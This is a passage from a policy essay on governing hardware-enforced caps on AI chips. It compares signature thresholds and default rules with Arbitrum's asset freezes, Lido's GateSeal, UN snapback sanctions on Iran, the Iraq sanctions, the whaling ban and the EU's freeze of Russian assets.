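The council left the release to the DAO. Aave Labs, KelpDAO, LayerZero, EtherFi and Compound (2026), in *Approve Release of Frozen ETH*, asked for the ether to go towards compensating the victims. They estimated that this would take 49 days:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Discussion on the forum | 7 |
| Non-binding vote | 7 |
| Delay before the binding vote | 3 |
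| Binding vote | 14 |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 |
| Sending the decision to Ethereum | 7 |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 |

The non-binding vote on the release ended on 7 May with 182.18 million ARB in favour and fewer than 2,000 against. The process was slow because it had fixed stages and because other people claimed the money. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, a forum thread about the proposal, served the DAO with a restraining notice from a US court. He represented people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, which LayerZero had blamed for the theft. The court later allowed the DAO to vote on sending the ether to Aave LLC, which would hold it while the case continued.

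The delay was easier to bear because the victims had another source of help. According to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a relief fund had secured over $300 million by 30 April. A country whose chips were frozen for 49 days might have no substitute for them.

In October the council froze assets again, after a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the council acted at 00:08 UTC on 30 October and secured about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB. Binance asked for the assets back on 5 November. By 2 December, votes in favour had reached 160.6 million ARB, above the required 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close on 4 December and any transfer would come at least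 18 days later, so the assets would stay frozen for at least 53 days even without legal delays.

Both freezes needed nine signatures to begin and a token-holder vote to end. But the slow release depends on the council's restraint, because the council could presumably use the same impersonation method to move the money again with nine signatures. Lido's committee can't do this, because its contract gives it no power to restart anything.

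If the DAO does nothing, the assets stay frozen indefinitely. The table compares this default with the others.

| System | Who can restrict | Who can release | If nobody acts | How the group changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound's 2019 design | The pause guardian | The guardian | The functions stay off | COMP holders appoint a new guardian |
| Lido's GateSeal | 3 of 6 committee members | The DAO, before the pause ends | The contracts restart within 14 days | The DAO approves a new GateSeal |
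| Arbitrum's April freeze | 9 of 12 council members | The DAO | The assets stay frozen | ARB holders elect members |

### Criticism of the April freeze

Some users of the social network X argued that Arbitrum couldn't call itself decentralised if a council could take ether from an address without its owner's consent. On Arbitrum's forum, most critics accepted that the council had been right to stop the thief but objected that no published criteria defined when it could do so.

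One of them, Robby Greenfield, called the freeze the right decision but noted that the method worked on any address. The council had since removed the impersonation function but could restore it whenever nine members agreed. Others asked who could request a freeze and what safeguards would prevent abuse. When delegates voted on the release in May, one again called for a standing policy on frozen assets.

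These criticisms are reasonable even though the April case was a clear theft. A threshold of nine out of twelve protects users against a few dishonest members, but it gives the honest ones no guidance on which cases justify a freeze. If AI chip key holders had a similar emergency power, they would need to write down its purpose as well as its threshold. The phrase "an acute AI risk" could cover a model that helps people build weapons, but also a rival's commercially successful model.

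The council's high threshold of nine signatures also applied to a repair. In May 2026 the council learned of a flaw in the contract that delays governance decisions on Ethereum. No funds were ever at risk, according to its notice of 24 May. The fix came almost 67 hours after the warning. Nine signatures are therefore workable for an urgent patch when the signers are elected for the job and can study the code, but seven governments might take much longer.

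### A restriction that ends by itself

GateSeal separates the decision to impose a restriction from the decision to extend it. Suppose seven key holders control AI chips that cap training runs at 10²⁶ operations. Any three can impose an emergency cap of 10²⁵ for 21 days, and five must sign to extend it. If fewer than five sign, the chips return to the 10²⁶ cap.

Three holders can then respond to a danger without waiting for reluctant governments. Because the lower cap expires automatically, they can't keep it in place by refusing to sign its removal, as they could with a permanent cap. Those who want the restriction to continue past the expiry date must find the signatures to extend it.

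This works only if the chip returns to its previous rules when the emergency cap expires, instead of locking. The lifetime extensions that Aarne and Petrie propose for flexHEG chips keep a whole ruleset in force, whereas an extension here would prolong only the cap.

### When the danger lasts longer than the pause

An expiring restriction works best when the problem can be fixed quickly. Lido's developers can repair a flawed contract and then let withdrawals restart. Governments that discover a dangerous training method may need months to agree on safeguards, but an AI developer could resume the training run when the restriction expires after 21 days. Because the developer would know the expiry date in advance, it might postpone the work rather than cancel it.

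If an extension needs five signatures, three key holders can end the restriction by not signing. Those three might include the government whose company is ahead. A lower threshold for extensions would make it harder for a few holders to end a justified restriction, but if it were as low as three, the three who imposed the restriction could keep renewing it forever.

Designers can make the first restriction longer, as Lido has done. Its first GateSeal paused contracts for six days. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* raised this to 11 days, twice the time the DAO needed to react plus one day. CircuitBreaker starts with 21 days, with about ten for two votes, four for the minimum Dual Governance delay and seven for analysis and coordination. The DAO can change the length to between 5 and 60 days.

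Designers can usefully copy Lido's method of measuring how long the wider group needs to decide and making the pause somewhat longer. Governments might need several months. An emergency cap that lasted that long would be more than a minor inconvenience, which would strengthen the case for requiring four or five signatures to impose it.

### Repeated pauses and permanent emergency powers

Eighteen consecutive 21-day pauses would cover a whole year. Lido prevents this by requiring the committee to ask the DAO to restore its power after each use. If a group of AI key holders adopted this rule, it should allow one use for the whole group, not one per member. Otherwise, governments A, B and C could impose one emergency restriction, and D, E and F could then impose a second. Restoring the group's power should require a larger number of signatures.

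That brings back the problem Four Pillars identified. After a false alarm, the group could not respond quickly to a real danger until enough holders agreed to restore its power. Separate single-use powers for separate dangers would help, as CircuitBreaker's separate pauses do, but each added power also gives a small group another chance to restrict chips.

The power to impose temporary restrictions can itself be renewed for years. Compound's community multisig has a separate power to cancel malicious proposals, which expires unless COMP holders renew it. It lapsed on 17 February 2025, and Compound's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025) did not propose renewing it until 26 March. That renewal lasted six months. A second proposal with the same title added 12 months, and Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) then extended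 the power to February 2030.

Lido's experience was similar. It called GateSeal a temporary solution and wanted the yearly renewals to be inconvenient, so that the DAO would look for a better one. The better solution was a permanent contract. In both projects, people found frequent renewals tedious or risky and chose to have fewer.

This suggests that AI key holders would eventually stop treating the renewal of an emergency power as a serious review, though each of Lido's pauses still ends within a fixed time. A missed renewal is also dangerous. Compound went at least 37 days without anyone who could cancel a malicious proposal, apparently because nobody renewed the power in time.

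### Differences between blockchains and AI chips

OpenZeppelin's case for delaying changes to Compound assumed that users who disliked a change could leave. Many blockchain users can move their money to a competing service, though not while a pause blocks withdrawals. A company that has filled a data centre with AI chips can't move them to a different group of key holders. It may be unable to replace the chips for years, so it needs stronger protection against abuse by key holders than a lender on Compound does.

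Token votes also differ from government signatures. People can get more votes by buying more ARB, which gives wealthy holders great influence, but most holders also lose money if the network fails. Seven governments with one key each have no comparable shared stake, and some may gain if a restriction hurts a rival more than it hurts them. Arbitrum's nearly unanimous vote to release stolen money is therefore weak evidence of how quickly rival governments would lift a limit on AI training.

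Blockchains are public, so anyone can check what a council has done. During the vote on the KelpDAO ether, a delegate in *[Constitutional] AIP* noticed that the transaction would send 0.05 ether less than the proposal stated. Another worked out that the difference would pay the transaction fee. Key holders couldn't inspect a secret data centre this way.

A pause on a blockchain also reaches every user at the same moment, because they all rely on the same contract. Each AI chip has to receive and install an emergency rule separately. With the three-month update interval in Aarne and Petrie's example, an owner could let a 21-day restriction expire without installing it.

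## UN sanctions on Iran: one state could bring them back

Lido's committee can stop withdrawals only for a limited time, and Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures to freeze anything. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a stronger power that let a single government trigger the return of open-ended sanctions on Iran. Three governments used it in 2025, and Russia and China still refuse to recognise the result.

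The Security Council has 15 members. A resolution needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the UK and the US) can veto it by voting against it. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. In July 2015 Iran made a deal with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union, accepting limits on the programme in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the deal unanimously six days later, in Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

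### The snapback procedure

Resolution 2231 provided for lifting the old sanctions but gave the states in the deal a way to bring them back, which diplomats call snapback. Paragraphs 11 and 12 set out the steps:

1. A participating state notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is "significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to continue the relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
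3. The Council votes on that resolution within 30 days of the notice.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at the end of the 30 days.

The Council therefore votes on whether to continue the relief, not on whether to restore the sanctions. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can send the notice and then veto the resolution to continue the relief. Every decision in the table needs nine votes and no veto, but a veto has a different effect in each.

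| What the Council votes on | Effect of one veto |
|---|---|
| Imposing new sanctions | There are no new sanctions |
| Continuing relief after a notice | The old sanctions return |
| Lifting the sanctions after they return | The sanctions stay |

Sanctions can also return without a veto. If seven of the 15 members withhold their votes, the resolution gets at most eight and fails. Germany has no veto, so it could send a notice but would depend on other states to defeat the resolution.

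### Why the negotiators wanted it, and what limits they set

Iran might have broken the deal once the sanctions were gone. Without snapback, the US and its European allies would have had to ask the Council for new sanctions, which Russia or China could have vetoed. When President Barack Obama defended the deal in August 2015, he told Americans that the US could trigger snapback without the support of other Council members.

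A low threshold for tightening can make some loosening easier to agree on, because a government takes a smaller risk by lifting a restriction if it can restore it alone. Suppose seven key holders are considering raising a training cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. A cautious state might agree if it could later restore the old cap alone, but refuse if it would first have to persuade four others.

The negotiators limited the power in several ways:

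- Only a state that took part in the deal could send a notice.
- Snapback restored the provisions of six earlier resolutions and could not add new ones.
- The returning sanctions did not apply retroactively to contracts that had complied with the deal and the resolutions.
- The power would end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless somebody had used it by then.

The deal also had its own dispute process, which could take about five weeks and was supposed to come before any notice to the Council. Iran added a deterrent by declaring that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its commitments.

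None of these limits required the notifying state to prove a breach. The resolution refers to what that state "believes", and no independent body had to confirm it. The Council said only that it intended to consider the views of the states involved and any opinion from an advisory board. If one AI key holder could restore a cap by accusing another of cheating, a stricter test would be needed, since the accuser might just want to slow down a competitor.

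The end date protected Iran from a permanent threat, but it also gave the other side a reason to act before the power expired. The procedure took 30 days, so a state that waited until October 2025 would have been too late.

### The US attempt of 2020

The US left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. On 20 August 2020 it nevertheless notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran. It argued that Resolution 2231 names the US as a participant and that the Council had never changed that. Thirteen of the other 14 members objected, mainly because they thought a state that had left the deal could no longer use its procedures.

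Indonesia and Niger, which held the Council's presidency in August and September, declined to act on the notice, and the Council did not vote on continuing the relief. The US announced on 19 September that the sanctions had returned, but almost no other country applied them. The remaining participants described Resolution 2231 as "fully in force", according to a report submitted to the UN Security Council. The Biden administration withdrew the US claim in February 2021, and the United Nations (2022) was still reporting on the resolution's implementation the following year.

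All sides agreed that one participant could start snapback, but they disagreed about whether the US was still a participant. A different threshold could not have settled that question. If snapback had required notices from three states, the US could not have started it alone in 2020, but the same dispute would have arisen if the US had sent the third notice. The Council also could not easily have removed the US from the list of participants, because the US could have vetoed the change.

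A chip's list of keys would settle such a dispute. If the list still included the key of a state that had left the agreement, the chip would accept that state's signature even if every other government objected. Drafters would have to decide when a departing state loses its key and how many other states must sign the removal. They would also have to consider that a state could trigger the restriction the day before it leaves.

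### The European notice of 2025

Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, 51 days before the power was due to end. Iran had gone far beyond the deal's limits and justified doing so as a response to the US withdrawal. The deal allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67%. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) cites an estimate by the UN's nuclear watchdog, the International Atomic Energy Agency, that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

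The three European governments offered to delay the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for this uranium and resumed talks with the US, but they concluded that Iran had not done enough. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to continue the relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. On 26 September a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the deadline by about six months failed by the same count. The sanctions returned the next day.

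The resolution received only four votes, so it would have failed without a veto. The episode therefore doesn't show whether other states would have accepted the return of sanctions that only one permanent member wanted. Snapback still mattered, because Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution imposing the same sanctions, even if the other 13 members had supported it.

### Sanctions that some states do not recognise

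The European Union reinstated its matching sanctions on 29 September 2025. Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as invalid. They argued that the three European governments had broken their commitments by keeping sanctions that the deal required them to lift in October 2023, and had not properly completed the dispute process. The Europeans replied that they had started that process in January 2020 and had kept the sanctions because of Iran's breaches. As in 2020, the two sides disagreed about who was entitled to send a notice.

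Both sides rely on Resolution 2231. Under it, all its remaining provisions and the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue were to end on 18 October 2025 unless the old sanctions had returned by then. If the European notice was valid, the sanctions continue indefinitely. Otherwise, they never came back, and the Council can no longer restore them through snapback.

The disagreement has also disabled the UN bodies meant to monitor the sanctions. Snapback revived a committee of Council members and authorised a panel of experts. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), members had not agreed on a chair for the committee by September 2026, so it could not work. China and Russia had rejected eight candidates for the panel in April.

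On 17 September 2026 the US asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the resolution. Russia also objected to holding the meeting, because in its view the Council had finished with the issue in October 2025 (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The British ambassador said the sanctions themselves remained binding on every UN member. France said it would study how to enforce them. One possibility, according to NDTV, is a monitoring team of several states, like the one set up for North Korea after Russia vetoed the UN panel there in March 2024.

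Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they could veto the monitoring because its mandate needed regular renewal. Designers of a chip agreement could make the same mistake. Suppose one key holder can restore a lower training cap, but inspections for chips outside the system need five of seven signatures each year to continue. Three holders could then end the inspections by refusing to sign, while the cap stayed in force on chips inside the system.

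Without a UN panel, it is hard to establish how far states have complied with the sanctions. Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran to evade them and of receiving Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. The US claims that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Both are political opponents of Russia and Iran, and no UN panel has checked their claims. It is clear, however, that two permanent members reject the legal basis of the sanctions and have blocked the experts who would monitor compliance.

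A government has to carry out a UN sanction, for example by ordering its banks to freeze an account, and it can decline. A chip that received a validly signed cap would enforce it even if the local government considered the signature illegitimate. This would help when a government ignores a justified restriction. In 2020, though, the US could not restore sanctions by itself because other countries refused to follow it. Objectors could not block a chip restriction this way after the update took effect, so the procedure would have to protect against unilateral restrictions beforehand. For example, designers could require notices from at least two states, or give the other key holders 30 days to stop the restriction with five signatures.

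A government that distrusted such a procedure could keep its chips outside the agreement or make its own chips. That would limit the power of whoever could trigger the restriction, but it would also leave more computing power unrestricted.

### Iraq and the reverse veto

The restored sanctions on Iran have no end date. To lift them, the Council would have to adopt a resolution that any permanent member can veto. The sanctions on Iraq worked the same way and lasted almost 13 years.

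The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. They banned nearly all trade except in medicine and, in certain circumstances, food. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the Council made relief depend mainly on disarmament. Relief also required the Council to agree that Iraq had met the conditions, and any permanent member could block that agreement.

The legal scholar David Caron described this problem in 1993 as the "reverse veto", which stops the Council from ending an action it has already taken. A state might vote for sanctions in an emergency and later be unable to end them without the consent of a permanent member with other aims. As a remedy, Caron considered having the original resolution set an easier voting rule for its own termination. AI key holders could do this with each restriction. For instance, an update that needs five signatures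 to impose a lower cap could also allow four to remove that cap after a year.

The Council lifted most of its sanctions on Iraq only in May 2003, after a US-led invasion had overthrown Saddam Hussein's government. Democracy Now! gives the vote as 14–0, with Syria absent.

A veto could block even partial relief. In 2001 the US and Britain proposed "smart sanctions" on Iraq, which would have let UN officials approve civilian goods directly while keeping controls on goods with possible military uses (MERIP, 2001). Russia opposed the plan. The US accepted a five-month extension of the existing arrangements because its representative feared that a veto would prevent the Council from raising the issue again (Arms Control Association, 2001). The British ambassador implied that Russia was protecting its financial relationship with Iraq.

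### Contracts on hold

The sanctions on Iraq also gave individual states power over exceptions. Under the oil-for-food programme, which began in 1996, Iraq could sell oil and use some of the money to buy humanitarian goods. Many of these purchases needed approval from the "661 Committee", which was named after the resolution that imposed the sanctions and had the same 15 members as the Security Council. Any member could block a contract, including those without a veto in the Council, as Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) reports.

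The table's weekly figures for May 2001 come from UN News' *Iraq*, and those for the following summer come from the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Oil-for-Food Background Information* (2002).

| Week ending | Released from hold | Newly put on hold | Total on hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2001 | 24 contracts, $42 million | 24 contracts, $238.4 million | About $3.7 billion |
| 28 June 2002 | 5 contracts, $3.6 million | 25 contracts, $59 million | About $5.3 billion |
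| 12 July 2002 | 50 contracts, $43 million | 79 contracts, $190 million | Almost $5.5 billion |

In each of these weeks, the new holds were worth more than the releases. By July 2002, 2,200 contracts were on hold, equal in value to about 15% of all the contracts the UN had approved since the programme began. Another 1,001 contracts, worth about $2 billion, had been approved but lacked funding because oil revenue had fallen short.

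Committee members told Reuters in February 2002 that the US had placed nearly all the holds. MERIP (2002) attributes about 90% of them, by value, to the US and Britain. Members often justified a hold by citing missing technical specifications or a possible military use. Some of those concerns may have been genuine, because Iraq had used chemical weapons and many ordinary industrial goods can help make them.

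Gordon (2016), in *Due Process and the Iraq Sanctions*, is much more critical. She describes US holds on child vaccines, antibiotics, toothpaste and cheese-making equipment, and argues that the US wanted enough economic pressure to bring about a change of government. The committee met in private and did not publish its members' votes, so other states and the public couldn't easily hold anyone responsible. When the press reported the hold on vaccines, US officials were embarrassed and sought a new procedure.

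The consensus rule also favoured the strictest reading of vague terms. The 1990 resolution allowed food exports only "in humanitarian circumstances". Cuba and Yemen, then members of the Council, argued that the risk of any food shortage was enough to meet this condition. The US, Britain and France demanded irrefutable evidence of famine or near-famine, and could impose their interpretation by withholding consent. Gordon reports that the committee allowed no food exports to Iraq until March 1991. Gordon (2024) lists the reverse veto, the holds and the consensus rule among the causes of the sanctions' severe harm.

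States could also use holds to bargain. In March 2002 the US released holds on more than $200 million of Russian contracts while seeking Russia's support for a new procedure. The Council adopted that procedure in May, in Resolution 1409. UN experts would compare each contract with a 300-page list of goods that might have military uses, and only contracts containing listed goods would need the committee's review. PBS (2002) reports that the change reduced the US role and gave more power to UN officials and disarmament agencies. The UN expected that none of the old contracts would remain on hold once it had sorted them under the new rules.

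AI key holders would face a similar choice if they allowed exceptions to a training cap, for example to train a large weather model. If every key holder could block any exception, one state could delay a rival's harmless work for years without explaining why. The group could instead require a written reason for each block and let the block expire after 60 days unless a second key holder supported it.

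## The whaling ban and the EU's freeze of Russian assets: what defaults do

The UN sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so they were harder to lift than to impose even though both took the same votes. A default can therefore create a ratchet even when the thresholds are equal. The international ban on commercial whaling has lasted for decades for the same reason. The EU's sanctions on Russia had the opposite default and would lapse unless every government agreed to renew them. In December 2025, the EU changed that rule for its largest block of frozen Russian assets.

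### Three-quarters in both directions

Under the 1946 Whaling Convention, each member government has one vote in the International Whaling Commission. A simple majority settles most questions, but changing a catch limit requires the support of three-quarters of the members voting, whether the change allows more hunting or less.

At first this rule protected the whalers. In 1980 the Commission voted on a ban on hunting sperm whales, the last of the great whales that fleets hunted widely. NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt* gives the result as 14 votes to six, with four abstentions. The ban won 70% of the votes cast, less than the rule required, so it failed and the hunting continued.

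On 23 July 1982 the Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from 1986. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, 25 members voted in favour, seven voted against and five abstained. The seven were Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil, all of which had whaling industries. The proposal needed 24 of the 32 votes, so it would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it.

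Since then the same three-quarters rule has protected the ban, because just over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep the limits at zero. The 1982 decision called for a review by 1990 but set no end date. If the ban had needed a three-quarters vote to continue past 1990, just over a quarter of the votes could have ended it.

Opponents of the ban won a majority in 2006, when the Commission declared, by 33 votes to 32, that the ban was "no longer necessary". Green Left's *Whaling moratorium threatened* explains that the declaration wasn't binding because it lacked a three-quarters majority. Opponents would have needed 49 of the 65 votes to change the limits.

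The three-quarters threshold still allows some loosening. In 2014 members approved a quota for subsistence hunting in Greenland by 46 votes to 11, according to AWI, an animal-welfare group. That was about 81% of the votes, and the US and the EU countries were in favour. An exception can pass when opponents of commercial whaling also accept it.

### Japan's proposal and departure

In September 2018 Japan proposed a package to restart commercial hunting of whale species it considered abundant. Japan also wanted a simple majority to be enough for some decisions that required three-quarters. The package needed 51 votes. According to One Green Planet, it received 27, with 41 against and two abstentions.

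Japan would have lost this vote under a simple majority too. A lower threshold would have mattered more in 2006, although some governments might have voted more cautiously if the declaration had been binding.

After the defeat, Japan's agriculture minister hinted that the country would reconsider its membership, as The Canary's *A big win for whales as a bid to resume commercial whaling* (2018) reported. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. It also ended its Antarctic hunt.

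Japan's exit made the ban safer inside the Commission but reduced the Commission's influence over actual whaling. At a 2024 meeting in Lima, with Japan no longer voting, members voted 37 to 12 for a resolution supporting the ban. EIA's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling* says the EU proposed the resolution partly because Japan had recently expanded its whaling. The same meeting narrowly failed to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. New sanctuaries also need a three-quarters majority, so the high threshold still blocks some new protections.

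The Commission counts only the votes cast, so a country that has left cannot block anything. But if a state left a chip agreement in which updates need five of seven signatures, the chip would still require five. Any two of the remaining six key holders could then block an update until the group changed the list of keys.

The departing state's existing chips would also stay under the system's control, because they would still accept only updates with five valid signatures. To escape, the state would have to buy or build chips without the restrictions. Few states could design and manufacture advanced AI chips, and doing so would take years. A state that expects to lose every important vote therefore has a reason to start building long before it leaves. If it succeeds, the other key holders lose control over much of its computing power, and the cap they made hard to loosen no longer covers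 one of the states they were worried about.

### Staying in and opting out

Members of the Whaling Commission can also exempt themselves without leaving. A new catch limit doesn't bind a government that objects within 90 days of the official notice, unless it later withdraws the objection.

Norway objected to the ban and still hunts whales. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation that has a similar effect. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection in the 1980s under US pressure and then caught whales under scientific research permits. Australia won a case against Japan's Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice in 2014, but Japan later started a new one, which ran until it left the Commission. The two countries with exemptions are still members, and the one that gave up its exemption has left. This fits the explanation that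 exemptions keep dissenters inside, though three countries are too few to prove it.

Exemptions make the whaling ban weakest for the governments that most want to break it. Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026) states that Japan, Norway and Iceland are the only countries to have conducted commercial whaling since the late 1980s. The ban doesn't fully explain why other countries stopped, since whaling was already declining in the 1970s. The International Whaling Commission also has no power to enforce its limits.

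Opting out would be more dangerous for AI chips than for whaling, because a single exempt state could train the model that a cap was meant to prevent, whereas Norway's catch doesn't undo the protection of whales elsewhere. A narrower exemption might be tolerable. For example, an objecting state could keep an old cap of 10²⁶ operations when the others lower theirs to 10²⁵, but still have to accept inspections. The others would at least know what it was training, though some might refuse to lower their own caps while a rival kept the higher one.

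### Sanctions that one government could end

In 2022 the EU froze the assets that Russia's central bank held there. They are worth about €210 billion, and most are at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. The freeze was one of the EU's economic sanctions, which all 27 governments had to renew every six months. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes the concern that a single veto could force the EU to return the assets to Russia.

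The freeze needed the consent of every EU government to begin and to continue, so any one government could end it by refusing to renew it. This made loosening easier than tightening, the reverse of snapback. Hungary threatened several times to withhold its consent. Андрійко (2026), in *Євросоюз зберіг санкційний курс щодо РФ*, reports that Hungary and other countries repeatedly used renewals for political bargaining.

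An expiry date can still be useful, because a reluctant government may agree more easily to a restriction that can't outlast its consent. The drawback is that the government can demand something in return twice a year, when the restriction comes up for renewal.

### The decision of December 2025

On 12 December 2025 the EU changed the default for the Russian central bank's assets. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) prohibits any transfer of them and has no expiry date. Governments adopted it under Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers economic emergencies and requires only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The regulation passed even though Hungary and Slovakia voted against it.

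Officially the freeze is still temporary. It should end when three conditions are met:

- Russia stops its war against Ukraine.
- Russia pays enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU.
- Russia's actions in the war no longer pose a serious risk of severe difficulties for the EU's economy.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review the regulation every year, starting by 31 December 2026. But the freeze doesn't end automatically if the Commission finds that Russia has met the conditions. To end it, the governments must amend the regulation by qualified majority, on a proposal from the Commission (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*). They can't vote without a proposal, and any 13 governments can block one, as can any four with more than 35% of the EU's population.

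The EU's freeze of Russian assets used to lapse unless all 27 governments agreed to continue it, but now it continues unless a majority of 15 agrees to end it. Lowering the threshold on its own would make a restriction easier to lift. The freeze became harder to end because the default also changed from lapsing to continuing.

Most of the EU's other economic sanctions still need unanimous renewal. In June 2026 EU leaders agreed to extend them for 12 months instead of the usual six, until 31 July 2027, according to Agence Europe's *At twenty-seven, Europeans decide to extend economic sanctions against Russia* (2026). Each government can therefore use its veto only half as often. Designers of AI chips could similarly weaken the threat of a refusal by making rulesets last longer, without changing any threshold.

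### Objections and lawsuits

In Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025), Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp argue that the December regulation breaks EU law. They regard the freeze as a foreign-policy sanction, which requires unanimity, and note that its wording is almost identical to the earlier sanction's. They say the EU's treaties forbid governments from using an economic power to avoid the foreign-policy procedure. The regulation's official justification is that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage in Europe, which would damage the EU's economy. One reader, Bruno Striebel, replied that the legal position is less clear, because the EU's highest court has not yet interpreted the relevant treaty article in its present form.

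Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta supported the freeze but reportedly added a statement that it should not become a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Kreilinger warns that governments opposed to the workaround may respond by vetoing other EU decisions. An outvoted key holder could similarly retaliate by refusing to sign routine patches.

Russia's central bank challenged the regulation on 27 February 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *Battle over Russia's frozen assets reaches EU's General Court* (2026) reports that the bank objects to the use of a qualified majority and claims that its property rights and immunity were violated. Hungary brought its own case, which appears in the Austrian Parliament's *Case before the General Court of the European Union Case C-186/26* (2026). Leichsenring and Popp think a Russian challenge is very unlikely to succeed, but that an outvoted member such as Hungary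 could get the regulation overturned. If that happened, the freeze would again depend on the older sanctions, and one government could end it by blocking their next renewal.

On 6 October РАПСИ's *Суд ЕС расширил число сторон в деле о заморозке активов ЦБ России* (2026) reported that 12 member states, the Commission and the EU's foreign-policy chief could take part in the central bank's case. The bank has also sued in Russia, where a Moscow court ordered Euroclear in May 2026 to pay it about €200 billion. In July the EU allowed its own courts to order claimants to stop pursuing such judgments, and the bank sued over that rule in September, according to Эксперт's *ЦБ обвинил Евросоюз в изменении законов ради вмешательства в спор с Euroclear* (2026).

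The threat that prompted the new default has since receded. In June all 27 governments backed the EU's joint position on Ukraine for the first time since March 2025. Világgazdaság's *Moszkva elébe megy Brüsszelnek* (2026) reports that Germany and several other countries again want to use the frozen assets to finance loans to Ukraine, now that Hungary's Viktor Orbán no longer vetoes such plans. The open-ended freeze is still in place because it doesn't have to be renewed.

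### Who benefits when nobody agrees

The table shows what happens in each case if no decision passes, and who can bring about that result by refusing to agree.

| Period | Result if no decision passes | Who can bring it about by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Whaling before the 1982 vote | Commercial hunting continues | Just over a quarter of the votes |
| Whaling under the ban | Commercial limits stay at zero | Just over a quarter of the votes |
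| Russian assets before December 2025 | The freeze ends within six months | Any one of 27 governments |
| Russian assets since December 2025 | The freeze continues | The Commission, 13 governments, or four with over 35% of the population |

The whaling ban and the EU's current freeze of Russian assets both stay in place if nobody acts. Before December 2025, any EU government could end the freeze by doing nothing.

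The choice of default would also matter for AI chips. Suppose every decision about a training cap needs five of seven signatures. If the cap expires unless the key holders renew it, it needs the support of at least five to survive. If it stays until they remove it, the support of three is enough, because the other four can't reach five signatures. The default therefore determines the outcome when three or four key holders support the cap. Raising the threshold widens this range. If every decision needs all seven signatures, the default determines the outcome when anywhere from one to six key holders support the cap.

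Control over the default can matter more than an extra vote. Suppose four key holders support the cap and three oppose it. Giving one opponent a second vote would bring their side to four, still one short of the five needed to remove the cap. An expiry date would end the cap without their needing any more votes, because its four supporters couldn't renew it. This assumes the chips return to looser rules when the cap expires. If they lock instead, as in Aarne and Petrie's scheme, an expiry date favors whoever wants to stop the chips.

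Key holders would therefore need to protect the default as carefully as the rules. In the EU, a qualified majority replaced a freeze that required unanimous renewal with one that requires no renewal. If four of seven key holders could make an expiring cap permanent, they could keep it without a fifth signature. Hungary could challenge the EU's decision in court, but an outvoted key holder might have no court that could hear its case. Even if it won a case, the chips would keep enforcing the cap until enough key holders signed a new update.

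## Who decides which class an update belongs to

Suppose three of seven key holders must sign an update that tightens restrictions, five must sign one that loosens them, and two must sign a routine patch. Somebody has to decide which number applies before anyone counts signatures. The effect of a software update is harder to see than that of a new whaling catch limit, which a member of the Whaling Commission can easily compare with the old one. NVIDIA and Microsoft have both released updates that unintentionally changed what devices could run, so even an honest description of an update can be wrong.

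### A driver that removed a limit

In early 2021, people were buying large numbers of graphics cards to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency they earned by running repetitive calculations. To keep cards available for gamers, NVIDIA launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that halved the card's Ethereum mining speed, but the limit held for less than a month.

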